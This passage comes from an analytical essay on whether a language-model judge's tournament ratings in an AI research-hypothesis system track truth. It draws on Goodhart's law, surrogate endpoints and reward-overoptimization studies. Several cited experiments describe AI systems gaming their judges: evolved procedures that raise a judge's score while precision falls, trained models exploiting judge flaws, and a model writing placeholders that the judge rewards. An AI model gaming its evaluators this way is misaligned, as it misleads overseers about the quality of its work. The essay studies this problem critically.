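| Bottom 30 | 3 | 18 | 24 |

A laboratory that tests five drugs chosen at random from the top 30 should expect three to work, whichever column is correct. The probability of getting exactly three is 38 per cent in every column, so that result is not evidence for one column over another. Testing 20 of the top 30 would give a better estimate of the 60 per cent success rate, but would still not show which column is correct.

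A high success rate could come from parts of the process other than the tournament. The system reads the literature before it writes anything, so it may propose mostly reasonable drugs from the start. The experts who choose among the candidates may also raise the rate, so the ratings could be uninformative even though 60 per cent of all the drugs a system lists are unlikely to work, as the uninformative column assumes they would. Suppose that only 9 drugs in each group of 30 would work, so the ranking is again uninformative. If experts were 3.5 times as likely to choose any given drug that works as any given drug that doesn't, about 60 per cent of their choices would work. We would again expect three successes out of five in the laboratory, even though the tournament had contributed nothing.

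Experts who know the disease can probably improve on a ranked list, and using them is good scientific practice. But the success rate then reflects the work of both the system and the experts, as did the favourable reviews of the 78 screened cancer proposals.

Plotting the five drugs by their individual ratings would not help much either. The standard error of a fitted slope is roughly

σ / (s√n)

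where n is the number of drugs tested, s is the standard deviation of their ratings, and σ is the standard deviation of the results, which is about 0.5 when around half the drugs work. Five drugs from the top of a ranking may have very similar ratings. If s is 20 points, the standard error is about 0.011 per rating point, or 112 percentage points for every 100 rating points. That is more than the entire distance between a drug that never works and one that always does. With ratings spread widely enough to make s equal to 150, it would fall to about 15 percentage points.

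The experiments also did not test any early hypotheses, so they can't show whether a late winner succeeds in the laboratory where an early hypothesis would have failed.

Finally, the published cases may not be typical. Google DeepMind says researchers from more than 100 institutions helped develop and test the system. Some have presumably tested hypotheses that failed, and scientists are less likely to write papers about those. Counting these failures would lower the overall success rate, and any failures of highly rated hypotheses would also be direct evidence about the ratings.

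### When the system also runs experiments

In August 2026, Google researchers reported on a version of Co-Scientist that helps carry out experiments as well as propose them. The abstract of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* describes results in materials science, biology and computer science, but does not mention any comparison between tournament ratings and experimental outcomes.

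The results add to the evidence that the system can produce ideas that work. It designed a safer way to make an MXene, a type of very thin layered material. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback. The product had a layered structure similar to the target's, but the researchers have not yet confirmed how its atoms are arranged. The system also adapted recipes for three semiconductors, and each grew on the first attempt. However, crystals made in the fast mode were smaller and less even than those from optimized recipes.

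The system predicted the patterns that engineered *E. coli* bacteria would form at different concentrations of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements on three of four features of the colonies' shape. The researchers acknowledge that the system was predicting results between known conditions, which is easier than predicting how a new organism will behave. Still, comparing a prediction with a measurement is a much clearer test than asking whether a judge finds a proposal convincing.

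The computer science result gives more reason for caution about automatic scores. The system, working almost entirely on its own, designed a program for answering medical questions that outscored six leading models on the HealthBench benchmarks. Three physicians then compared the program's answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. The program had a statistically significant advantage in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harm. If there were no real differences and the nine tests were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance 37 per cent of the time. With only three physicians, the study could also have missed real improvements. But the automatic grader's scores correlated poorly with the physicians' throughout, so the program's large lead on the benchmark did not reliably predict what physicians would prefer. The grader was a language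 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, though it was scoring medical answers rather than hypotheses.

Ratings become harder to interpret once a tournament includes experimental results. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system for biology that uses a tournament because "untested hypotheses lack a direct empirical metric". Every eligible hypothesis is compared with every other, draws are possible, and the ratings are meant to track how well the evidence supports each hypothesis. When the evidence can't separate two explanations, the system proposes an experiment, and the judge uses reviewed observations in later matches. This gives the judge better information, but a hypothesis may have a high rating because its experiment has already succeeded. Only its rating before the experiment could show whether the judge had predicted the result.

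In the original Co-Scientist studies, by contrast, the laboratory work took place outside the tournament, as *Model Discovery Agent* notes. The ratings of the leukaemia candidates were therefore predictions, which Gottweis and colleagues could compare with the laboratory results if they also tested lower-ranked candidates.

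## Why a correlation can fail once a system selects on the score

Even if a judge's scores are a fair guide to which hypotheses in a pool are true, they can be a poor guide to whether the pool is improving. So Premise 4, which concerns a system that selects and rewrites hypotheses based on the judge's verdicts, needs separate support.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. Her version, which most people now know as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

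Selecting on an imperfect score often works quite well, so the correlation does not always fail. Whether it works depends on the kind of errors in the score, and on whether the system only picks high-scoring hypotheses or also changes them.

### Heart drugs that improved the measure

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements used in place of an outcome because they are quicker to observe. For example, heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats.

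The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked that it suppressed the extra beats. Among the patients who responded, they then randomly assigned some to a drug and the rest to a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

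The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the doctors expected, and extra beats really were correlated with death. But suppressing them did not repair the damaged heart, and the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms of their own. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) calls this type of failure causal Goodhart, in which a proxy can be correlated with a goal without causing it, so changing the proxy may not change the goal.

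In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate needs before it can replace the real outcome in a trial. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. He added a much more demanding criterion. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on whether they received the treatment. Extra heartbeats fail this criterion, because a patient with few of them was in more danger if a drug had suppressed them.

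In a tournament, the treatment is more time in the loop, the surrogate is the rating, and the outcome might be whether the hypothesis is true. Prentice's demanding criterion then requires that a hypothesis rated 1400 be equally likely to be true whether the system wrote it at the start or the end of a run. The GPQA check pooled early and late answers, so it tested only whether the rating predicts the outcome.

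### Selection with normal errors

A simple model shows what selection does. Let

score = quality + error

where the error is whatever makes the judge's score differ from the hypothesis's real merit. Suppose first that quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. If the correlation between score and quality is r, a hypothesis that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected quality r × z standard deviations above average.

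The scores from Co-Scientist's better reviews had a correlation of 0.226 with quality on the bioRxiv papers. These scores aren't Elo ratings, but the correlation can still serve as an example.

| Hypotheses in the pool | Score of the top one | Expected quality of the top one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

Both columns are in standard deviations above average. Selection helps, and it helps more with a larger pool. The top hypothesis of 100 would be better than one picked at random about 66 per cent of the time, and the top one of 1,000 about 70 per cent of the time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If quality has no upper limit, errors are independent of quality, and extreme errors are rare enough, a stricter cutoff can raise expected quality as far as we like.

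However, the score greatly exaggerates the gain. A correlation of 0.226 implies that the standard deviation of the error is 4.3 times that of quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the top score in a pool of 100 is about 11.1 above average, and error accounts for 10.5 of that.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and compares it to drafting a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. The paper describes this form as the easiest to deal with, because we can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much to discount the score. Here that means multiplying by r, so someone must first have measured r.

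The correlation is also weaker among the hypotheses a scientist is likely to read. A correlation of 0.226 across all hypotheses falls to about 0.07 within the top 1 per cent by score, because the scores there are close together. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors the correlation within the selected group approaches zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly.

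They also solve a case in which quality has an upper limit, as the probability of being true does. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common than in a normal one. Above a certain score, average quality stops improving as the score rises. With the same overall correlation of 0.226, the selected hypotheses would have an average quality of 0.57, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool. This gain of 0.23 standard deviations would be the same for the best of 100 and the best of 1,000. The scores would keep rising, with no sign that quality had levelled off.

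### Rare but very large errors

Some judges may be nearly right most of the time but occasionally wildly wrong. Their errors then have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, as with personal wealth. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of the selected items falls back to the average as the cutoff rises. This happens because an extreme score requires either extreme quality or an extreme error, and when extreme errors are much more common, they account for almost all extreme scores.

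Suppose the judge's score exactly equals quality for 99 hypotheses in 100. The other one contains something that misleads the judge, such as a plausible but false statement about a protein, and it gets a bonus so large and so variable that its quality no longer affects its rank. In any pool that contains such hypotheses, one of them will rank first, and its quality will be average.

| Hypotheses in the pool | Chance that none is misleading | Expected quality of the top one |
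|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.39 |
| 30 | 74% | 1.51 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.00 |

This judge would pick the better of two random hypotheses 99 per cent of the time, so it would do almost perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test. But if a system wrote 1,000 hypotheses instead of 30, selection would no longer have any benefit. Elo ratings offer little protection because, although they ignore margins and so keep a misleading hypothesis from getting an enormous rating, it would still win nearly all its matches and reach the top.

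El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when errors follow a power law, one type of heavy tail, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top candidates, which is worse than a return to average. They estimate that with such errors, even an overall correlation of 0.9 may not justify picking fewer than about half of the candidates.

Some evidence suggests that language models used as scorers do not behave this badly. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during its training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 short chatbot texts looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. The result is mildly reassuring, but a tournament judge compares long scientific proposals, and 16,000 ordinary responses may include very few of the odd ones that matter.

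### When the error depends on the text

Both cases assume that the judge's errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and describe a judge that scores excellent and terrible hypotheses perfectly but middling ones erratically. Its errors on hypotheses within one standard deviation of average are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then go mostly to middling hypotheses that the judge happened to overrate. If quality is normally distributed, raising the score cutoff from 1 to 3 would lower the average quality of the selected hypotheses from about 0.74 to about 0.34.

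At still higher cutoffs, the average slowly rises again towards a limit of 1, because the better of the middling hypotheses need less luck to pass and eventually make up most of those that do. Kwa and colleagues instead give the limit as 0, which misses this effect.

The system described so far only picks among finished texts. Co-Scientist also rewrites them, which is closer to giving patients a drug than to selecting patients with few extra beats. A rewrite can change the judge's error directly. If it changes quality by a and the error by b, the judge favours the new version whenever a + b is positive. A revision that lowers quality by 1 and raises the error by 3 therefore counts as an improvement of 2.

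*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A scoring model can then learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

Rewriting probably makes this problem worse, because a system can make a hypothesis look truer just by changing the words, which is easier than learning something about cells or proteins that would make it truer. Quality can keep falling as long as the system can make such wording changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which pursuing the score lowers quality without limit, although the judge's average error is zero at every level of quality.

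### Which errors more matches remove

Playing each hypothesis in many matches can give a tournament an advantage over a single review, but only if the judge's errors vary from match to match instead of repeating.

Suppose the earlier correlation of 0.226 describes a single verdict. If the judge's errors were independent from one verdict to the next, the average of 20 verdicts would have a correlation of 0.72 with quality. If the judge made the same error about a hypothesis every time, the correlation would stay at 0.226 however many verdicts were averaged. If half the error variance were of each kind, averaging 20 verdicts would raise the correlation to 0.30, and no number of verdicts could raise it above 0.31.

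Random errors include those from presentation order and chance variation in a language model's output. Repeated errors include a general bias toward detail or confident prose. A mistake in a hypothesis's review also recurs, since the judge reads that review before every match. Gaps in the literature cause repeated errors too. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and lacks systematic access to negative results. If a laboratory has tested an idea, found it false and never published the result, the idea will look untested in all of its matches.

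Ratings alone can't reveal an error that the judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers detailed hypotheses, those hypotheses win just as often as they would if detail made them better. Yang and Shi cite earlier work that reaches the same conclusion about judge scores in general.

Co-Scientist can also turn an occasional error into a repeated one. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug that may not pass from the blood into the brain. If 90 per cent of reviews mention this problem, the Meta-review agent's advice is meant to ensure that all later reviews do. The advice helps when the complaint is correct, but it also spreads a common mistaken complaint to every review, and more matches will then no longer average out the error.

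### How verdicts reach later hypotheses

In Co-Scientist, the judge's verdicts can influence what the system writes next by at least five routes:

- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the five with the highest ratings.
- The Meta-review agent summarizes the match debates along with the reviews, and the system adds the resulting advice to every agent's prompt.
- The Reflection agent uses tournament results to adjust its reviews, which the judge then reads before later matches.
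- The Generation agent receives an overview of research directions that the system bases on its top-ranked hypotheses.
- The supervising program compares how well different methods are working, such as writing new hypotheses and evolving old ones, and decides how often to run each agent. It has only the system's own reviews and ratings to go on.

Gottweis and colleagues nevertheless write that the Elo rating "is not the direct optimization target", and that its rise emerges from the system's feedback loops. Their supplement calls the rating "a key metric that guides the self-improvement feedback loops". Both statements can be true, but the first is less reassuring if the rating helps guide the system's improvement.

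The defence has some force, because nobody trains the model to raise its ratings and the published prompts contain no instruction to do so. The Evolution agent's instructions are, for instance, to make an idea more feasible or to look for an unconventional alternative. A few rounds of such rewriting put much less pressure on a score than reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. The strongest measured cases of inflation may therefore overstate the risk here, including the one from Yang and Shi, who optimized a system directly for a judge's score.

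However, none of the calculations above requires anyone to aim at the score. The first two cases need only selection by score, and the third needs only rewriting that responds to the judge's complaints. The defence therefore affects how much inflation to expect but does not rule it out. It would be more persuasive if the rising ratings had come from a judge whose verdicts had no influence on the run.

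### What the safeguards can catch

Literature search is the most valuable safeguard in principle, because it is the only one that brings in information from outside the model. It can expose a hypothesis that contradicts published findings and supply evidence for details the Evolution agent adds. It can't help much with a claim nobody has tested, which is the kind a scientist usually wants from the system.

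Debate-style matches mainly reduce random error, such as the effect of presentation order, although they also did better than the short prompt on top-ranked exam answers. But the same model simulates every expert in a debate, so all the experts have the same gaps in knowledge. Yang and Shi cite several studies in which debate and self-refinement failed to correct errors without outside feedback.

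The debate prompt also lists "sufficiency of detail and specificity" as a consideration. When the Generation agent uses a debate to write hypotheses, its prompt tells the simulated experts to criticize each other's level of detail. The advice from the ALS run calls for specific molecules and locations in the cell. The system therefore encourages detail when it writes hypotheses, judges them and gives advice. But the ALS advice also warns against ideas too complex to test and against premature claims to have found the "key switch" for the disease, and the Evolution agent sometimes simplifies a hypothesis.

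New versions must also compete with old ones, but the same judge decides those matches, so this protects a good hypothesis from a worse revision only when the judge ranks the two correctly. The old version stays in the pool even if it loses, so a scientist who reads far enough down the list may still find it.

### The published KIRA6 proposal

Gottweis and colleagues publish the full text of a long proposal about KIRA6, the drug that slowed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Near the end, the proposal includes the claim that its attention to drug resistance, more varied cells, drug combinations and specific mechanism "address the feedback from the previous version". A leukaemia researcher would never have seen a previous version, so the remark would be useful mainly to a reviewer or judge inside the system, which might give the proposal credit for answering its critics.

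The remark shows that feedback shaped the text, but not that the rating was inflated. Testing a drug on more kinds of cells is good practice, so the new version may well have been better. To establish inflation, someone would need the earlier version, both versions' ratings, and an independent judgement of how good each one is.

Such a text might keep growing in response to reviews like the one published with the proposal. The plan already contains 13 kinds of experiment, including tests on several other leukaemia cell lines and on patients' cells. The review still lists limited detail in some areas as a weakness and recommends extending the testing to other cell lines and patient samples.

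The laboratory results also show how a specific prediction can fail when the general idea succeeds. According to the proposal, KIRA6 would harm leukaemia cells more than healthy ones, especially leukaemia cells with a mutation called FLT3-ITD, such as the MOLM-13 line. Halving the viability of MOLM-13 cells took 1,750 nanomolar of the drug, compared with 180 for the non-leukaemic control cells and 10 for KG-1a, a different leukaemia line. The drug did slow leukaemia cells, as proposed, but the prediction about MOLM-13 was wrong. Rewriting may not have caused this error, since the researchers themselves named MOLM-13 in a similar request about another drug.

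### A judge that favours detail

A judge's preference can be well founded at the start of a run and misleading by the end, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose half of a system's first drafts are careful and contain three specific details, and the other half are quick and contain one. The hypothesis in a careful draft is true 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a quick one. The judge prefers whichever hypothesis has more details. Among first drafts this works fairly well, with an AUC of 0.62.

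The rewriter now adds one detail to every hypothesis in each of five rounds. Each new detail has a 90 per cent chance of being right if the rest of the hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Details | Chance that every claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first draft | 1 | 20% |
| Careful first draft | 3 | 40% |
| Quick draft after five rounds | 6 | 12% |
| Careful draft after five rounds | 8 | 24% |

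The judge prefers each new version to the one before, so later hypotheses get higher ratings throughout the run, but the average chance that a hypothesis is entirely true falls from 30 per cent to 18 per cent. Among the final versions alone, the judge still has an AUC of 0.60, so checking only those would reveal nothing unusual. When the first drafts and final versions compete in one tournament, the AUC is 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A rating can therefore fail Prentice's criterion while still predicting truth within each round.

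Rewriting makes each hypothesis less likely to be true, but the original idea inside it is as likely to be true as before, and the added details may make it easier to test. How much less likely depends on how reliable the details are. If a literature search made each detail 99 per cent certain, the careful drafts would end up 38 per cent likely to be true and the quick ones 19 per cent, so the rewriting would do little harm. But the judge would still rank a rewritten quick draft above a careful first draft that was twice as likely to be true.

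## Experiments that tracked judged quality and truth together

The judge that favours detail was a thought experiment with invented numbers. To test whether real systems behave this way, researchers have to raise a judge's score deliberately and measure truth separately. Yang and Shi did this in November 2026 with short scientific claims. The share of true claims fell by about half or more when they optimized a procedure for a judge's score, but it rose slightly when a procedure drafted extra claims and kept a third of them.

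### Claims that a table can settle

The first of their two tables, NAS-Bench-201, records the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three collections of images. Each network is built from a block with six connections, called edges, and each edge carries one of five operations. The table covers all 5⁶ (15,625) possible networks of this kind.

One claim about how two design choices interact is that setting edge 2 to a 3×3 convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring points of an image, has a lower effect on accuracy when edge 0 is missing. Yang and Shi check it by calculating

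d = (average change in accuracy when edge 0 is missing) − (average change when it is present)

Edge 2 can be changed in this way in 12,500 of the networks, and edge 0 is missing in 2,500 of those. The difference d is −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three image collections. A claim counts as true only if the difference has the stated direction and is at least 2 points on all three, so this one counts as false because the first difference is 0.07 points too small.

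By this rule, 11 per cent of the possible claims about the first table are true. The second table, HPOBench, covers 30,000 settings of a simpler neural network, and 41 of the 296 possible claims about it are true.

Nobody can look up a hypothesis about ALS in this way. The claims also have a fixed form and only a one-sentence explanation, so a system can do little to make them more persuasive by adding mechanisms and controls. If judged quality and truth diverge here, it must be mostly because of which claims the system makes.

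### A procedure evolved for the judge's score

Each run produced ten claims. In the baseline, a model wrote all ten in reply to one request. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored each set's novelty and quality from 1 to 10 each, for a total between 2 and 20.

Opus also served as an optimizer that rewrote the procedure for producing claims. It could change the roles the model played, how many claims the model drafted, the rule for choosing among them and a short strategy text. In each of three rounds, it proposed three new procedures, and Yang and Shi ran each one six times. The best of the three replaced the current procedure if it scored higher. The optimizer never saw which claims were true.

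Yang and Shi evolved the procedure with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first table. They then applied it unchanged to two other models and to the second table, with 24 new runs for each combination.

| Table and model | True claims, baseline | True claims, evolved | Judge's score, baseline | Judge's score, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | – | – |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
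| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench, Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The judge scored the first pair of runs only later, and gave the evolved sets 0.67 points more. The judge's score therefore rose for all three models on both tables, while precision fell by 46 to 68 per cent. The evolved procedure used about six to seven times as many tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), so a chart of the judge's score against test-time compute would have shown an improvement.

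Much of the fall is explained by the strategy text, which banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". These kinds are the most often true. On the first table, 27.5 per cent of claims that depend on what the changed edge carried before are true, as are 17.3 per cent of claims that depend on another edge being missing. Only 6.7 per cent of the remaining claims are true, and their share of Sonnet's claims was 3 per cent in the baseline and 74 per cent under the evolved procedure. Advice from Co-Scientist's Meta-review agent could have a similar effect.

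The evolved procedure did not generally find more surprising truths either, which might have made its lower precision acceptable to a scientist. Yang and Shi counted the true claims that a panel of other models had rated less than 50 per cent likely, and the number fell in four of the six comparisons. With Opus on the first table, it fell from 6.96 per run to 2.75. On the second table, where the baseline also produced many claims rated this unlikely, 80 to 96 per cent of them were true, compared with 35 to 43 per cent under the evolved procedure. The shift toward less likely claims therefore can't explain the whole fall in precision on that table. On the first table, the baseline produced too few such claims to compare.

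Before the optimization, the judge's quality score tracked truth reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.53 with the number of true claims over 72 earlier runs. Its novelty score tended to be higher, as it should be, for claims that other models rated unlikely. The problem was adding the two scores together. When Yang and Shi removed the explanations and had Opus judge the claims again, the evolved procedure had an advantage in novelty but not in quality. GPT-6 Astra, acting as a second judge, gave the evolved sets higher novelty and lower quality in all six comparisons, so its total score barely changed. Co-Scientist's judge also combines correctness and novelty in a single verdict, so a gain in novelty could hide a loss of correctness too.

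Yang and Shi also tried the procedure on a private table that the models could not have seen in training. The judge's score rose from 6.63 to 8.75, while precision fell from 40 per cent to 3 per cent, about what random claims would achieve. They do not rely on this result, which comes from only eight runs of each kind.

These figures all come from one evolved procedure from one optimizer run, so they are not enough to estimate how often optimizing for a judge has this effect. The optimizer also worked explicitly to raise the score, which no agent in Co-Scientist does, and the judge scored whole sets instead of comparing two hypotheses in a debate. But as in Co-Scientist, the models' weights stayed fixed and the judge influenced later claims only through prompt text. Premise 4 therefore failed in the closest available test of it.

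### Thirty drafts, ten kept

Yang and Shi's other main result came from an optimizer that instead targeted the number of claims that were true according to the table but that other models rated below 50 per cent likely. In the procedure it found, a model drafts 30 claims and then, in a second call, keeps 10, choosing claims that it rates at least 55 per cent likely but predicts other models will rate below 50 per cent.

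In 24 new runs with Sonnet on the first table, 83 per cent of the selected claims were true, compared with 79 per cent in the baseline. To measure whether they were also less obvious, Yang and Shi calculated

R = Σ(T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability of the claim according to the panel, adjusted to match how often such claims are true. A true claim that the panel considered 30 per cent likely adds 0.7, while a false claim that it considered 97 per cent likely subtracts 0.97. The selection procedure raised R from 1.10 to 2.87 per run.

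The model received no outside feedback during these runs, so extra test-time compute can improve a list of claims without it. However, the optimizer had already used outside information from the table to find the procedure. Co-Scientist's designers had no such table for biology.

Precision rose only slightly for more than three times as many tokens. Drafting more claims lowered the share that were true, since picking ten at random from each pool of 30 would have given a precision of 74.5 per cent. Much of the gain from selection only offset this drop. A second batch of baseline runs had a precision of 74 per cent, compared with 79 in the first, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

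A simpler rule, to keep the ten claims most likely to be true, also reached 82 per cent precision. But it kept obvious claims, and R was slightly lower than in the baseline. The wording of a selection rule can therefore matter even when precision stays the same. It is less clear why the better rule worked. Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely the claims were to be true. It rated 27 per cent of the claims it had kept as at least 55 per cent likely, compared with 45 per cent of those it had rejected.

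The gain in R also depends on a few claims that came up repeatedly. The claim about edges 0 and 2 contributed most. The baseline often included it, the panel considered it 97 per cent likely, and it is false by 0.07 of a point. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the gain over the original baseline almost disappears. The procedure has been confirmed only for Sonnet on one table.

Even so, the result fits the simple model of selection, which predicts that choosing among finished claims helps when the judge is somewhat informative. The procedure made this choice once and rewrote nothing. A tournament that only ranked first drafts might help in the same way.

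Yang and Shi also let models design 100 small experiments and read the real results before making claims. GPT-6 Astra's precision rose from 89 to 94 per cent on the second table but fell from 69 to 50 per cent on the first. Sonnet's precision on the first table fell from 79 to 45 per cent, apparently because the model generalized from individual networks that were not typical. These results suggest that new evidence improves hypotheses only if the system interprets it well.

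### Much stricter selection

Keeping ten claims out of 30 is mild selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers measured the effect of much stricter selection. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using its verdicts on pairs of answers. Then they generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and picked the one that a small model scored highest.

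With more answers to choose from, the small model's score for the winner kept rising. The large model's score for the same answer rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here n is the number of answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the small model. The true score peaks when d equals α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

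The quantity d measures how far selection moves the winning answers from what the language model would normally write. It grows slowly, from 1.9 when picking the best of 100 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Picking the best of 300 finished hypotheses would give a d of about 2.2, which is not necessarily past the peak. The formula does not cover a system that also rewrites the winners, as Co-Scientist does.

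Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the possible gain depends on the number of verdicts a reward model has learned from. Under their assumptions, the gain in true score can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the amount of optimization (d² in the previous formula), M is the number of comparisons by the true standard, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit without more comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard, a formula of this shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain.

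Matches in a hypothesis tournament do not count toward M, because they are decided by the judge, which is the proxy. More test-time compute raises K but adds no experimental results. But the formula can't provide a number for Co-Scientist, since a language model has already learned a good deal of science before its first match. The "true" score in both studies also comes from another model, so they show a proxy diverging from the standard it learned to imitate and don't directly measure factual accuracy.

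### Wrong answers that other judges also accept

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the correct answers to school arithmetic problems as a factual standard. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model to write more answers like those it had accepted. He kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first.

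Zhou first rewarded answers that the judge accepted. After two rounds of this training, the judge accepted 94 per cent of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72 per cent, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for being correct, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, had therefore caused the gap to grow.

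Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share accepted rose from 48 to 57 per cent with a Llama judge and from 76 to 92 per cent with a Gemma judge. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through 55 per cent. Four language models besides Co-Scientist's own judge also preferred Co-Scientist's output, but Zhou's result shows that such agreement can't rule out inflation.

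On arithmetic problems, Zhou got the judge to accept fewer wrong answers by making it write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. It then accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when Zhou merely told it to recompute. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, so it can't be used for most new hypotheses.

Co-Scientist does not train its model during a run, so Zhou's experiment on selection alone is more relevant. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them. Zhou then selected a program that the model had accepted, if there was one. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the share of selected programs that the model accepted rose from about 47 to 88 per cent, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

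This happened even though the judge could somewhat distinguish right programs from wrong ones. In a check on single programs, it accepted 44.5 per cent of the wrong ones and about 88 per cent of the right ones, the latter based on Zhou's other figures. Part of that difference may come from pooling easy and hard problems, as in the GPQA check. Recognising that a problem is easy doesn't help the judge choose among 16 programs for it.

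Zhou's judge was much weaker than Co-Scientist's, and it accepted or rejected each program separately. A debate comparing two programs might have exposed errors that the judge missed in a single reading. Zhou notes that his results do not cover debate.

### Where inflation is most likely

Inflation in Zhou's experiments depended on how often the model was wrong. If a judge accepts a share p of answers and a share a is correct, the gap p − a can't exceed 1 − a, the share that is wrong. When the arithmetic model could reason before answering, it was right about 84 per cent of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 points. No inflation appeared on a set of factual questions that the model already answered well. Most new scientific hypotheses are probably false, so the limit allows a much larger gap for them.

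A tournament would also hide such a gap, because it has no overall acceptance rate that could rise suspiciously far above the share of true hypotheses.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) also found that difficulty mattered. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, they tested whether they could predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. They added small numbers of worthless answers of 14 kinds to a small model's training data, then trained it on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, always on hard problems.

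In all 12 cases, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product of the rate at which the model wrote that kind of answer and the rate at which the judge accepted it. The judge's error rate alone identified the right flaw in only 6. For example, if a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90 per cent of the time but the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, the product is 0.0009. If the judge accepts another kind 30 per cent of the time and the model writes it in 5 per cent of attempts, the product is 0.015, about 17 times as high.

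These were planted flaws in a small model, and the judge had the correct answers for reference. Training also repeats its rewards over hundreds of steps, far more than the rounds of rewriting in a tournament. But if the same principle applies, testing a judge on bizarre texts will miss the biases that matter most. Language models add plausible detail to proposals all the time, so a judge's slight bias toward detail could affect ratings more than a serious judging error that the system rarely triggers.

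Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, ran into such problems while training a model to write research ideas. Their judge compared each idea with the abstract of a published paper on the same question and rewarded a match. The researchers tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge. The model learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague, or specific but irrelevant. In one case, it wrote a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own version with the abstract and gave the reward.

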